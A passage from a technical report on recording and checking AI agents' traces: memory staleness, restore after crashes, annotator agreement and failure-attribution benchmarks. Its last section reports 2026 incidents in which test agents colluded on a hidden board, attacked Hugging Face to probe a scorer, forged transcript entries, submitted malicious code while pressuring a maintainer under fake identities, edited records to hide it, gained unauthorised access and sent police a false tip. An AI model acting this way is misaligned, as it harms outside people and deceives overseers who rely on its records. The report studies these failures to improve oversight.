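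Suppose the customer's account closed at 09:00, and the bank's notice reached the store at 10:00. A refund at 09:30 would have gone to a closed account, but the shop could not have known. A refund at 10:06 would have gone to the same closed account after the notice had arrived. If the store kept only the closing time, both refunds would look like avoidable mistakes. If it kept only the time of the notice, the 09:30 refund would look correct, and the shop might not notice that the customer was still waiting for the money. With both times, the shop can find both refunds and see that only the later one was avoidable.

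In practice, LEDGER treats the date of the message reporting a change as the date the change took effect. If a message says "we migrated last Tuesday", LEDGER records the migration as taking effect on the day of the message, not last Tuesday.

*post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a bitemporal search system that uses valid time to reconstruct what was true on a past date and recording time to reconstruct what the system would have answered then. An auditor needs the second reconstruction to explain an agent's decision.

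A bitemporal store can also distinguish a change in the world from a mistake in the record. In *TGMS* (2026), a graph database for agents, "retract" ends the period in which a fact was true, while "correct" replaces a version that was wrong and keeps a record of the error. If the customer changed banks, the shop would retract the old account, and earlier refunds to it would remain correct. If a clerk had mistyped the account number, the shop would correct it and need to check every refund that used it. TGMS takes its recording times from a hybrid logical clock, so they always increase.

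Validity periods also let a program check memory items for contradictions. *TOKI* (2026) defines a contradiction as two facts with the same subject and property, different values, and overlapping valid times. Two refund accounts for one customer would not conflict if the first ended when the second began. The rule works only for properties that have one value at a time, since a person can, for example, take two medicines at once.

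Some values also change and later change back. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) includes such cases in its test set. If a customer moved to a new bank and later went back, a store that identified versions only by account number might treat the current account as invalid.

### How agents handle outdated memory

Few memory systems do much checking of this kind. Wang and colleagues rated seven of them on how they handle conflicting and outdated items. A rating of "information only" means the system exposes relevant information but has no mechanism that acts on it.

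| Memory system | Conflicts | Outdated items |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents, Reflexion | None | None |
| MemoryBank, MemGPT | Information only | Information only |
| LongMem | None | Partial |
| Mem0, A-MEM | Information only | Partial |

NeuroTaint and FIDES, which track influence during a run, got the top rating for conflicts but only a partial rating for outdated items. They can follow how the current run uses an item, but they do not supply its history.

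Graphiti, a memory system that records when facts stop being valid, is not in the comparison. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested it with 150 real facts that had changed, such as the team an athlete plays for. Graphiti marked 157 of 179 replaced versions as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks. The current version came first for only 34.7 percent of questions, and for 83.3 percent when Murshed changed the search to favor valid items. If the trace included the marks, a checker would find many of these reads of outdated facts. Mem0 returns no validity dates, so the same check could not be run on it.

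Identifiers can also be misleading. One older release of Mem0 sometimes gave a memory the identifier of the new fact but left the old text in place. Murshed found that this release returned the current version first for 91.3 percent of questions when judged by identifier, but for 57.3 percent when judged by text. A checker that relied on the identifiers would miss these outdated memories.

Ranking the current version of a fact first does not always improve a model's answers. In a larger test on 468 facts, an ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first 53 percent of the time. Sorting the top two results by date reduced this to 4.9 percent, but the old version usually stayed in the model's input. With sorting, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 55.8 to 32.9 percent, while GLM-4.6's rose from 61.1 to 67.7 percent. When the input also showed the year of each statement, both models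 scored at least 94 percent with or without sorting.

To isolate the effect of the old version, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four statements, including the current fact, and then replaced an unrelated statement with the outdated fact. Accuracy on 74 questions fell from 100 to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100 to 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B. All 50 new errors repeated the outdated value, even though the prompt explained which statements were newer. Part of the effect may come from the models' own knowledge, since the outdated values were often true in the real world and the updates were invented.

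A wrong date can do more harm than no date. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models an outdated note alongside the correct current information. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed a plain outdated note. Across combinations of other features, dating the note later than the current information made this model 56 percentage points more likely to follow it, and the smallest model 26 points more likely. A date only one day later was enough to have an effect. The refund agent creates the same situation when it copies an old account number into a new memory entry. Larger models may react differently.

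In all these cases, a new fact directly replaces an old one. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested 400 less direct conflicts. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, which makes the cycling memory a poor basis for planning next week's commute. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026, answered 55.2 percent of the questions correctly. It did much better when asked whether the old fact still held than when a question assumed that it did.

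Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, which scored 17.8 percent, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. When new information arrived, LightMem found the related old item in 60.5 percent of cases, but it flagged only 3.3 percent of those items for an update. The old and new items then both stayed in memory with no record of a conflict. A checker would count zero violations, because it can detect the use of an invalid item only if that item has been marked invalid.

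A prototype by Chao and colleagues determines what each new piece of information invalidates when storing it. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 percent with the prototype and 8.7 percent without it. Such systems would also make the violation count more informative, as long as their validity judgements are correct.

### Restoring an agent after the world has moved on

After a crash, a harness can restore an agent's earlier state from a saved checkpoint, but this leaves the outside world as it is. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that removing turns from a prompt does not undo a file write or an outgoing request.

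Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint after the order lookup, then the script pays the $40 refund and the computer crashes. The restored agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. If the harness instead marks the refund as paid and saves the checkpoint before the payment, a crash between the two steps makes the restored agent skip a payment that never happened. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) concludes that no ordering of checkpoints and outside actions is enough by itself. It recommends transactions, lasting records of completed actions, or idempotent requests, which have no further effect when repeated.

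Idempotency usually relies on recognising a repeated request. *ACRFence* (2026) found in experiments that language-model agents write different tool calls after a restore, which duplicate detection then misses. If the refund agent made up a new payment reference each time, the payments service would treat them as two separate refunds. It would be safer for the harness to derive the reference from the order and the refund request.

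Restoring an agent to an earlier state can corrupt its trace. For example, an agent might make a payment, be restored, and pay again. If the harness restores the log along with the agent, the first payment disappears from the trace. The trace then contains one payment and the database contains two, but the checker finds no contradiction. *The Agent Operating System* instead requires a retry to preserve the record of the failed attempt. Restoring would also reset any event counters to their earlier values, so the trace should label events before and after the restore as separate branches.

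The restored input may also be out of date. If the harness restores the agent at 15:00, the model still has the lookup result from 10:05, even if the order has changed since. Testing validity only when the agent reads an item would miss this, so a checker should also retest everything in the restored input.

Some of the abandoned state may not be visible. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit in which data left on the model's server changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new request did not contain the discarded text. A trace that recorded the full text of every request would still have missed this influence.

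The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a mechanism for rolling back agents' actions in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that anyone who discovers a bad record can find which effects need compensating actions.

### What a count of zero can hide

The table compares five records of the refund run. The number of checks is the denominator for the violation count.

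| Record | Violations | Checks | Relations and reads that could not be checked | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace and graph | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The same without times | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.80 |
| The original without the memory read (2) and the lookup result (4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Empty trace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Invented run with plausible times | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0.00 |

Counting the checks exposes the empty trace and the one without times. Deleting the two awkward events leaves one check, which might not look suspicious in a short run, but the deletion also lowers completeness. The invented run has as many checks as the original and passes them all, so only a comparison with an independent record would reveal that none of its events happened.

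Reporting each kind of violation separately would keep hundreds of clock errors from hiding a few late reads of account numbers.

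## Judging recorded relations by annotation

A graph can pass every time check and still contain a wrong relation, such as the refund agent's declaration that the account number was derived from the order record. To measure provenance accuracy, a person or a language model usually reads the trace and judges whether each recorded relation is correct.

### Telling similar relations apart

Wang and colleagues give each relation a decision test and name the relation annotators are most likely to confuse it with. The table applies five of these comparisons to the refund run.

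| Easily confused | Question that separates them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use and depend-on | Would the step have gone differently if the item had been absent or different? | The model's input named a courier, but changing the name did not affect the payment, so this is only a "use" |
| Depend-on and trigger | Did the item affect how the step went, or whether it happened? | The price set the amount, while the existence of a valid order led the agent to pay at all |
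| Derive and support | Does the source bear out the content that came from it? | A reply that misquoted the price as $400 would derive from the lookup result (4) without support from it |
| Contradict and invalidate | Does one item have enough authority to rule out the other? | An unverified email naming another account contradicts the memory item (2), while the bank's notice invalidates it |
| Derive and update | Does the new content replace the old in the same place? | Overwriting the customer's entry is an update, while saving a summary elsewhere is not |

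Annotators also need a threshold for how much evidence counts as "support". The script's "OK" (8) is some reason to believe the reply's claim that the refund has gone through (10), but a strict annotator might accept only an entry in the payments database. If the annotators do not state their threshold, a second team cannot reproduce their labels.

Wang and colleagues also describe two cases on which annotators most often disagree. In one, a tool's output changes the agent's decision but doesn't justify the agent's claim. For example, a tool might return "OK" before the agent writes a reply. If an error message would have changed that reply, the step that wrote it depended on "OK", whether or not "OK" supports what the reply claims.

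The other case is a false memory item that causes an action. The test for "support" takes the item's content as given, and a valid account number would be a good reason to pay that account, so the item supports the payment. An annotator who knows that the customer's account has closed may refuse to mark it that way. The bank's notice adds "contradict" and "invalidate" relations to the graph without erasing the earlier ones, so an auditor can see both that the item influenced the payment and that it was wrong.

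### Why annotators draw different graphs

Annotators who know the tests can still disagree about what happened. Suppose the refund agent wrote a short plan to check the order and then pay before it looked up the order, and its input also contained a shop rule that delivery charges are not refundable. Three annotators mark the relations that lead to the script call (5). To keep the graph small, the example leaves out the customer's request.

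| Relation | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Share of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The call depended on the memory item (2) for the account | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The call depended on the lookup result (4) for the amount | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The lookup result (4) triggered the call | Yes | Yes | No | 2/3 |
| The plan triggered the call | No | No | Yes | 1/3 |
| The call depended on the delivery rule for the amount | Yes | No | No | 1/3 |

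The dispute over the trigger is whether an observation or an earlier plan caused the step. Either answer is reasonable, because the plan made payment the next step and the lookup result met the plan's condition.

The agent may not have needed the delivery rule. Annotators B and C imagine deleting it, in which case the agent would still pay $40. Annotator A imagines a different rule, under which the shop also refunds a $5 delivery charge and the agent pays $45. As in a replay, the answer depends on which change the annotator imagines.

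Annotators can also divide the run into steps differently. If one treated the lookup and its result as a single step, their relations would start from a different node, and a program comparing the graphs would count those relations as errors unless someone matched the nodes first.

### Three ways to score the same graph

Wang and colleagues propose three responses and leave open which one the field should adopt.

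The first lists all the acceptable graphs and counts a system as correct if it produces any of them. The second scores individual relations against all those the annotators marked, weighting each by the share of annotators who marked it. The third uses a standard form, such as the minimal sufficient graph, in which every relation is necessary to explain the output under replay. If the agent still makes the same payment without the plan or the delivery rule, the minimal graph contains only the first three relations in the table.

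The next table gives scores for four possible outputs, assuming that the annotators' three graphs are the acceptable ones. Weighted recall is the total weight of the relations a system found, divided by the total weight of all five (3.33). Wang and colleagues give no formula for weighted precision, so the table uses the average weight of the relations in the output.

| System's output | Acceptable graph? | Weighted precision | Weighted recall | Precision against minimal graph | Recall against minimal graph |
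|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as B: both dependencies, lookup as trigger | Yes | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same as C: both dependencies, plan as trigger | Yes | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both dependencies and both triggers | No | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Only the two undisputed dependencies | No | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

C's graph is fully correct under the first rule, but a third of its relations are wrong under the last rule. The output with both triggers fails the first rule but has the highest weighted recall.

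The first rule ignores how close a wrong graph is to an acceptable one and how many annotators preferred each acceptable graph. The list of acceptable graphs can also become long. Two independent disputes with two answers each allow four graphs, including one that none of these annotators drew, and ten such disputes allow 1,024.

Weighting gives partial credit, but it ignores which relations belong together, so a system can score well by mixing two incompatible readings. It also rewards leaving out every disputed relation, which gives a system perfect precision. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting each type of relation separately, which helps because scores can differ between types. For the output that matches C, precision and recall are 1.00 and 0.86 for "depend-on", but both are 0.33 for "trigger". However, a relation that only one careful annotator noticed keeps its low weight even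 if a replay confirms it.

The minimal graph avoids arguments about unneeded passages, but it doesn't show when two sources supply the same information. If the order record had also listed the account number, there would be two minimal graphs, one with each source, and the scorer would have to choose one.

### Separate scores for logged and judged relations

Relations that the runtime logged don't need these rules, and scoring them together with inferred relations can hide errors in the inferred ones. For example, a graph with 90 logged relations, all correct, and 10 inferred relations, 5 of them correct, has an overall accuracy of 0.95. Logging another 100 correct relations would raise this to 0.975, although half the inferred relations would still be wrong.

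A scorer also has to check how the runtime determines what to log. *CausalFlow* logs dependencies by fixed rules, such as recording that a reasoning step depends on the most recent reasoning step and on any observation it refers to. Comparing these dependencies with the log would confirm that the program followed its rules, but not that one step affected another. The dependencies should count as inferred until somebody tests them.

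For relations that the agent declared, Wang and colleagues distinguish two errors. A citation error occurs when the agent cites a source that annotators judge not to support the claim. An attribution gap occurs when the agent does not cite a supporting source. Measuring either error requires keeping the agent's declaration and the annotator's judgement as separate relations, even when they connect the same two items.

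### How much experts agree

Wang and colleagues argue that agreement between annotators limits the score a system can achieve, so anyone who reports provenance accuracy should report agreement too. The limit is not strict, since a system could match the majority view better than a typical annotator does, but low agreement makes a high score hard to interpret.

The most detailed evidence concerns a related task, finding the steps that made a run fail. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently label every step of 289 runs, explain each fault and describe what the agent should have done instead. The experts had between 5 and more than 10 years of relevant experience and spent about 346 hours in total. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a cause of failure, all three marked only 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8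 percent, and just one marked 56.1 percent. These figures imply an average F1 score of about 0.48 for one expert's marks against another's.

In and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different ideas of a correct strategy. For example, one analyst may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts one that starts by writing code. They rank steps by the share of experts who marked them, and score a model by how closely its ranking matches. This resembles Wang and colleagues' weighting rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs from a hand-built system and 0.79 on runs from automatically built ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random guesses. Combining the answers of three models raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

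In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they were by accepting only one answer. The results partly support this, but some of the disagreement could also be error. The labels come from reading the runs, so they do not show whether correcting a disputed step would have prevented the failure.

Judgements closer to "support" may be no easier. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents' statements were grounded. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.398, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

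### Benchmarks that label failures

Three widely cited benchmarks label agents' traces differently. TRAIL labels individual errors, MAST labels the kinds of failure in a whole run, and Aegis labels the faulty agents and what each did wrong.

For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging labeled errors in 148 traces of web research and code repair. They recorded each error's location, category, evidence, description and impact. They found 841 errors, 42 percent of which were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. Labeling a trace took almost two hours, including four rounds of checking.

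Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement because reviewers changed the labels on only 5.31 percent of spans in 33 research traces and 5.63 percent in 30 coding traces. This is weaker evidence than independent labelling, since a reviewer who sees an existing label may accept it. The percentages also count spans without errors, which are the majority. If 29 percent of spans in these traces have at least one error, as in the whole benchmark, the roughly 62 changes would equal almost a fifth of the number of spans with errors.

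Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, did best in the original tests. Its score for finding both the right location and the right category was 18.3 percent on the research traces and 5.0 percent on the coding traces. Part of the difficulty was that many traces were too long for some models to read in full.

Some errors that a model seems to report wrongly may be real errors that the annotators missed. *AgentCompass* (2025) used TRAIL partly to look for such errors. Location accuracy can instead overrate a model. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the share of a model's reported error locations that match an annotated one, so a model that reported one obvious error and missed the rest could score 100 percent.

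MAST is a list of 14 failure modes, such as skipping a necessary check or withholding information from another agent. Six experts helped develop it, and annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 in the agreement studies. This is much higher than the figure in *The Collaboration Tax*, but the MAST annotators refined their categories over several rounds of these studies and did not have to identify the step responsible for a failure.

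*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labelled failed runs without annotators. It started with runs that had succeeded under fixed settings. A language model then altered an agent's input or replaced its response to introduce one or more of MAST's failure modes. If the run now failed, the planned errors became its labels. This produced 9,533 labelled runs.

The method shows that the changes caused the failure, but not that each change was necessary. If a run contained two planted errors, one of them might have been enough to cause the failure. A later agent could also make a new mistake in response, which the labels would not include.

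Kong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on these runs. It identified the right agent and failure mode together with an F1 of 0.166, against 0.079 for o3, the best of the larger models without this training. On Who&When, which people labeled, the trained model's F1 fell to 0.040, about half the 0.081 of gpt-oss-120b, which also lacked the training. Kong and colleagues call the transfer to human labels strong. That fits the improvement over the original Qwen model, which scored 0.000, but not the comparison with gpt-oss-120b.

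All three benchmarks take the trace as given and test how well somebody can diagnose a failure from it. Deshpande and colleagues note that they did not check information outside the traces. If a script paid a customer twice but the trace recorded only one payment, an annotator would have no error to mark, and a model that found none would be scored as correct. A high score is therefore evidence that traces are useful, but it does not measure whether they are complete. It also does not measure provenance accuracy, because the labels describe faults and not the relations between ordinary steps.

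### Models as annotators

Language models make labelling cheaper, but they also disagree with one another. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each chose the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. Their valid answers were unanimous in 766 runs (51 percent), and two of the three models agreed in another 346. The remaining 384 runs went to manual review. Unanimity is also weaker evidence that a label is correct if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

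Models may also classify the same failure differently. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes a run in which the agent answered that its tools could not determine a politician's country. One model classified this as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact. Both labels are understandable, and a clearer rule for classifying refusals would probably resolve the disagreement.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares a model's labels with human ones. The step the model labeled as an error's origin was within one step of the human annotators' decisive step in 59 percent of cases. An error's origin and its decisive step can differ, so this figure is not a pure measure of accuracy. The protocol tied every label to a line in the trace, which makes the labels easy to check, but the study did not rerun the agents to test whether a correction would have prevented the failure.

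### Checking annotators against replay

Replay can show whether annotators are right about dependencies, as well as whether they agree. In the refund run, a reader found four dependencies for the script call. The replays confirmed all four and revealed a fifth, so the reader's coverage was 0.8 and the false-edge rate was 0.

In a larger comparison, annotators could label a set of runs without seeing any replay results. Researchers would then test the relations that the annotators marked and a random sample of those that nobody marked. Annotators could also label artificial runs with known causes, like those that *Causal Agent Replay* uses to validate its method.

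Such a comparison could settle many disputes about "depend-on" and "trigger" if the researchers stated which changes they made to the input. Disputes about "support" would remain, because people would have to decide whether the script's "OK" was a good enough reason to tell the customer that the money had been paid.

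## What investigators could establish from agents' records

On several occasions in 2026, AI agents under test acted against real people and organisations, and investigators used the agents' records to work out what had happened. The investigators did not score the records for completeness, dependency coverage or temporal consistency, so reading their findings in those terms is an interpretation.

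The largest incident took place at OpenAI in July. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of security tasks. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks could not be solved by the intended route. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them helped attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

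The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had a smaller incident the same month while testing models' ability to attack a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

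Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, describes milder conduct, some of it on US government websites. In one case, a model sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

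| Incident | Main records | Who held them | Time until somebody noticed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board | OpenAI | Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after the first break-in |
| UK AISI's test | Transcripts of 122 runs, and network monitoring | UK AISI | Up to three days |
| False police tip | The model's transcript, and the tip itself | Anthropic and the police | About two months, including the time to report it |
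| Unauthorised access in January 2026 | The model's transcript | Anthropic | About seven months |

### How much the transcripts contained

Wijk and colleagues measured something close to trace completeness by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only slightly over 90 percent of it. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, partly because the agents' isolated environments sometimes reset.

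A sample of 100 messages leaves some uncertainty. If 91 had a match, for example, the 95 percent interval would run from about 84 to 95 percent. The sample also covers only messages on one board, and the transcripts may have captured the agents' actions on Hugging Face's servers better or worse than their messages.

The board was also an incomplete reference. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through the same software repository. Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but did not check it carefully. Agents also passed files, though probably not many, to one another through outside services.

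The selection of transcripts also affected what investigators could establish. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Even if every transcript were complete, such a set could show what the intruders did but not how many agents read the board and did not join the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had contacted the board. Wijk and colleagues significantly revised their report after each return visit.

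In UK AISI's incident, the end state would have been a poor substitute for the transcript, because when somebody publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

### False entries

Some of the OpenAI transcripts recorded events that never happened. Many agents wrongly expected the benchmark's scorer to read their transcripts, and some developed ways to make a transcript show one command while another ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent.

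The false entries they found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the recorded command should have printed one word, but the recorded output was another. A program could search for such contradictions wherever the command determines the output. A careful forgery would contain no contradiction, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that they had missed some, so 7 percent is a minimum for the share of transcripts affected. It is not the share of events that are false, because a transcript with one false entry may have thousands of true ones.

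A hash chain would not have exposed a careful forgery, but a second record kept out of the agents' reach could have.

### Order without timestamps

The OpenAI transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so they allowed almost no checks of temporal consistency. OpenAI told the investigators that it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct the missing times, so the investigators estimated them.

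The estimated times were good enough for an hour-by-hour account. On 11 July, for instance, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one agent confirmed a method that worked. For events only minutes apart, the record of which agent had read which message is better evidence of their order than the estimated times.

Investigators could not tell from the order of events alone which agents had influenced others. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, and another did the same about five hours later. Wijk and colleagues believe that the second agent had the idea independently, because in its reasoning it was responding to overcrowding on the board and treated the mailbox as a new convention. Some hours later, a third agent inspected an existing mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention. A graph that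 linked each mailbox to the previous one would have been right about the third agent but probably wrong about the second.

### Motives without a replay

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. This fits the fact that many of the agents had already decided their tasks were impossible. But the evidence is largely what the agents said in their reasoning and messages.

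Replays could have tested these motives, but the investigators could not run them. About 95 percent of the agents used an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Testing dependencies later therefore requires keeping the model available as well as keeping a complete trace.

The investigators could still trace who had assigned work to whom. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that originated with a single coordinating agent. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent. An assignment in an agent's input is evidence of a "use" but not of a "depend-on".

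The way the investigators had to read the records added to the uncertainty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in model usage. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The same model had powered about 5 percent of the agents under investigation, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

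### What Mythos 5's attack depended on

UK AISI was able to run replays. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduces the work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the project's maintainer as a simulated person. If the attack depended on that mistake, correct information should have stopped the attack.

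Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the run just before the model submitted the malicious code. By then, a summary had replaced the earlier part of the run in the model's input, as usually happens when a run grows too long. They inserted between 0 and 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They tested nine different numbers of statements, with 25 replays for each. A simulator supplied the tool results, so nothing reached the internet.

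With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behavior did not change. Even with all 16 statements, it continued the attack in every replay. When the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

The model's answers depended on the information about the maintainer. Its decision to continue showed no such dependence, but it did depend on whether the summary contained an explicit prohibition. An investigator who relied on the model's stated belief would probably have recorded the wrong dependency. The replays could have missed a small effect, though, because a model that stopped one time in ten would still continue in all 25 replays about 7 percent of the time.

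More importantly, none of these replays used the original input. The real summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly implied that real people were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced them with neutral wording in every version, including the one with no added statements. The replays therefore do not show how much the original wording contributed to the attack.

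The result also varies with the question. When the researchers asked whether continuing would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked despite saying that it would. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

Investigators who read only the reasoning would have learned less. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the replays that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, the models often gave invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. A common one, a citation error in Wang and colleagues' terms, was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers also have.

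Some dependencies in the incident also crossed between runs. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used. The trace of a later run could show that its agent had read the instructions, but identifying which agent wrote them also required records from the earlier run. Dependency coverage calculated one run at a time would miss these links.

### Records that nobody had read

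The table separates failures to record events from failures to read existing records. Better logging would have filled the gaps in the OpenAI transcripts but would not have shortened most of the delays.

| Failure | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The trace lacked something | Activity lost in resets, and no times for individual actions | Store each event, with its time, outside the agent's environment |
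| The trace contained something false | Commands that never ran | Keep a second record that the agent cannot alter |
| Nobody read the trace in time | UK AISI's test and the false police tip | Monitor runs as they happen |
| A search left the trace out | The January incident | Check which runs the search covers |
| A reviewer could misjudge the trace | Reasoning that makes a harmful act look acceptable | Judge the actions separately from the reasoning |

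The false police tip is the simplest example. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site and claimed to have seen somebody matching a description near the scene. The police marked the tip as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. The public learned of it on 9 October, 83 days after the tip.

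Anthropic's report quotes the message its model sent to Philadelphia police, so the company evidently had a record of it. The police had the message too, but it read like a tip from a member of the public. Neither organisation recognised what it had until somebody at Anthropic reviewed the run. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited several kinds of action, such as creating accounts, but not submitting forms. Replaying the run with a rule against submitting forms could test whether the lack of one mattered.

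UK AISI's transcripts also went unread at first. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but the alert came on 28 July, from general security monitoring that had detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. The records were therefore good enough for a fast response once someone had a reason to open them. UK AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar conduct, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

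OpenAI, too, got an early warning from a side effect when agents' heavy use of the software repository caused an outage on 4 July. The outage led to a security investigation the next day. OpenAI replaced the repository, which erased the messages on an earlier board, and restarted its experiments on 7 July. Agents began communicating again the next day. OpenAI has said that agents had used such boards in training since May. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

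The January incident shows that a search can miss a transcript even when it is looking for that kind of event. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The scan left out a set of transcripts from tests in which Claude also had access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and the omitted set contained the January incident, the fourth.

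Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, found the four known incidents again, and found no others as severe. This is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of the search, since a method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. The search could also miss an incident if the transcript recorded a script's name but not the addresses it contacted.

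Review can fail even when it covers the right transcript. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor for stored transcripts would probably not have flagged one of Mythos 5's other incidents, because the model's reasoning justified its actions. A trace that includes more of the model's reasoning could therefore make a monitor less likely to flag an incident.

Both organisations have responded with monitoring during the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. UK AISI is introducing a monitor that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope.

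### How far the cases generalise

These are incidents that somebody noticed and an organisation chose to publish. An incident with no record, or with a record nobody opened, could not have become a case report. The cases therefore probably overstate how often agents' records are good enough to explain what happened.

The investigators' access was also limited, as they could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues indicated where they considered a redaction important. The investigators did not examine how the conduct arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that investigating such questions could take weeks or months.

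Anthropic investigated its own models, and UK AISI investigated its own test. The UK AISI case has had more outside scrutiny than the false tip, because researchers at both organisations read the unredacted transcripts and published separate analyses. METR is also to review the transcripts.

None of the reports gives a rate for agents in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, but UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a meaningful rate either, because only a small fraction of those transcripts showed signs of internet access.

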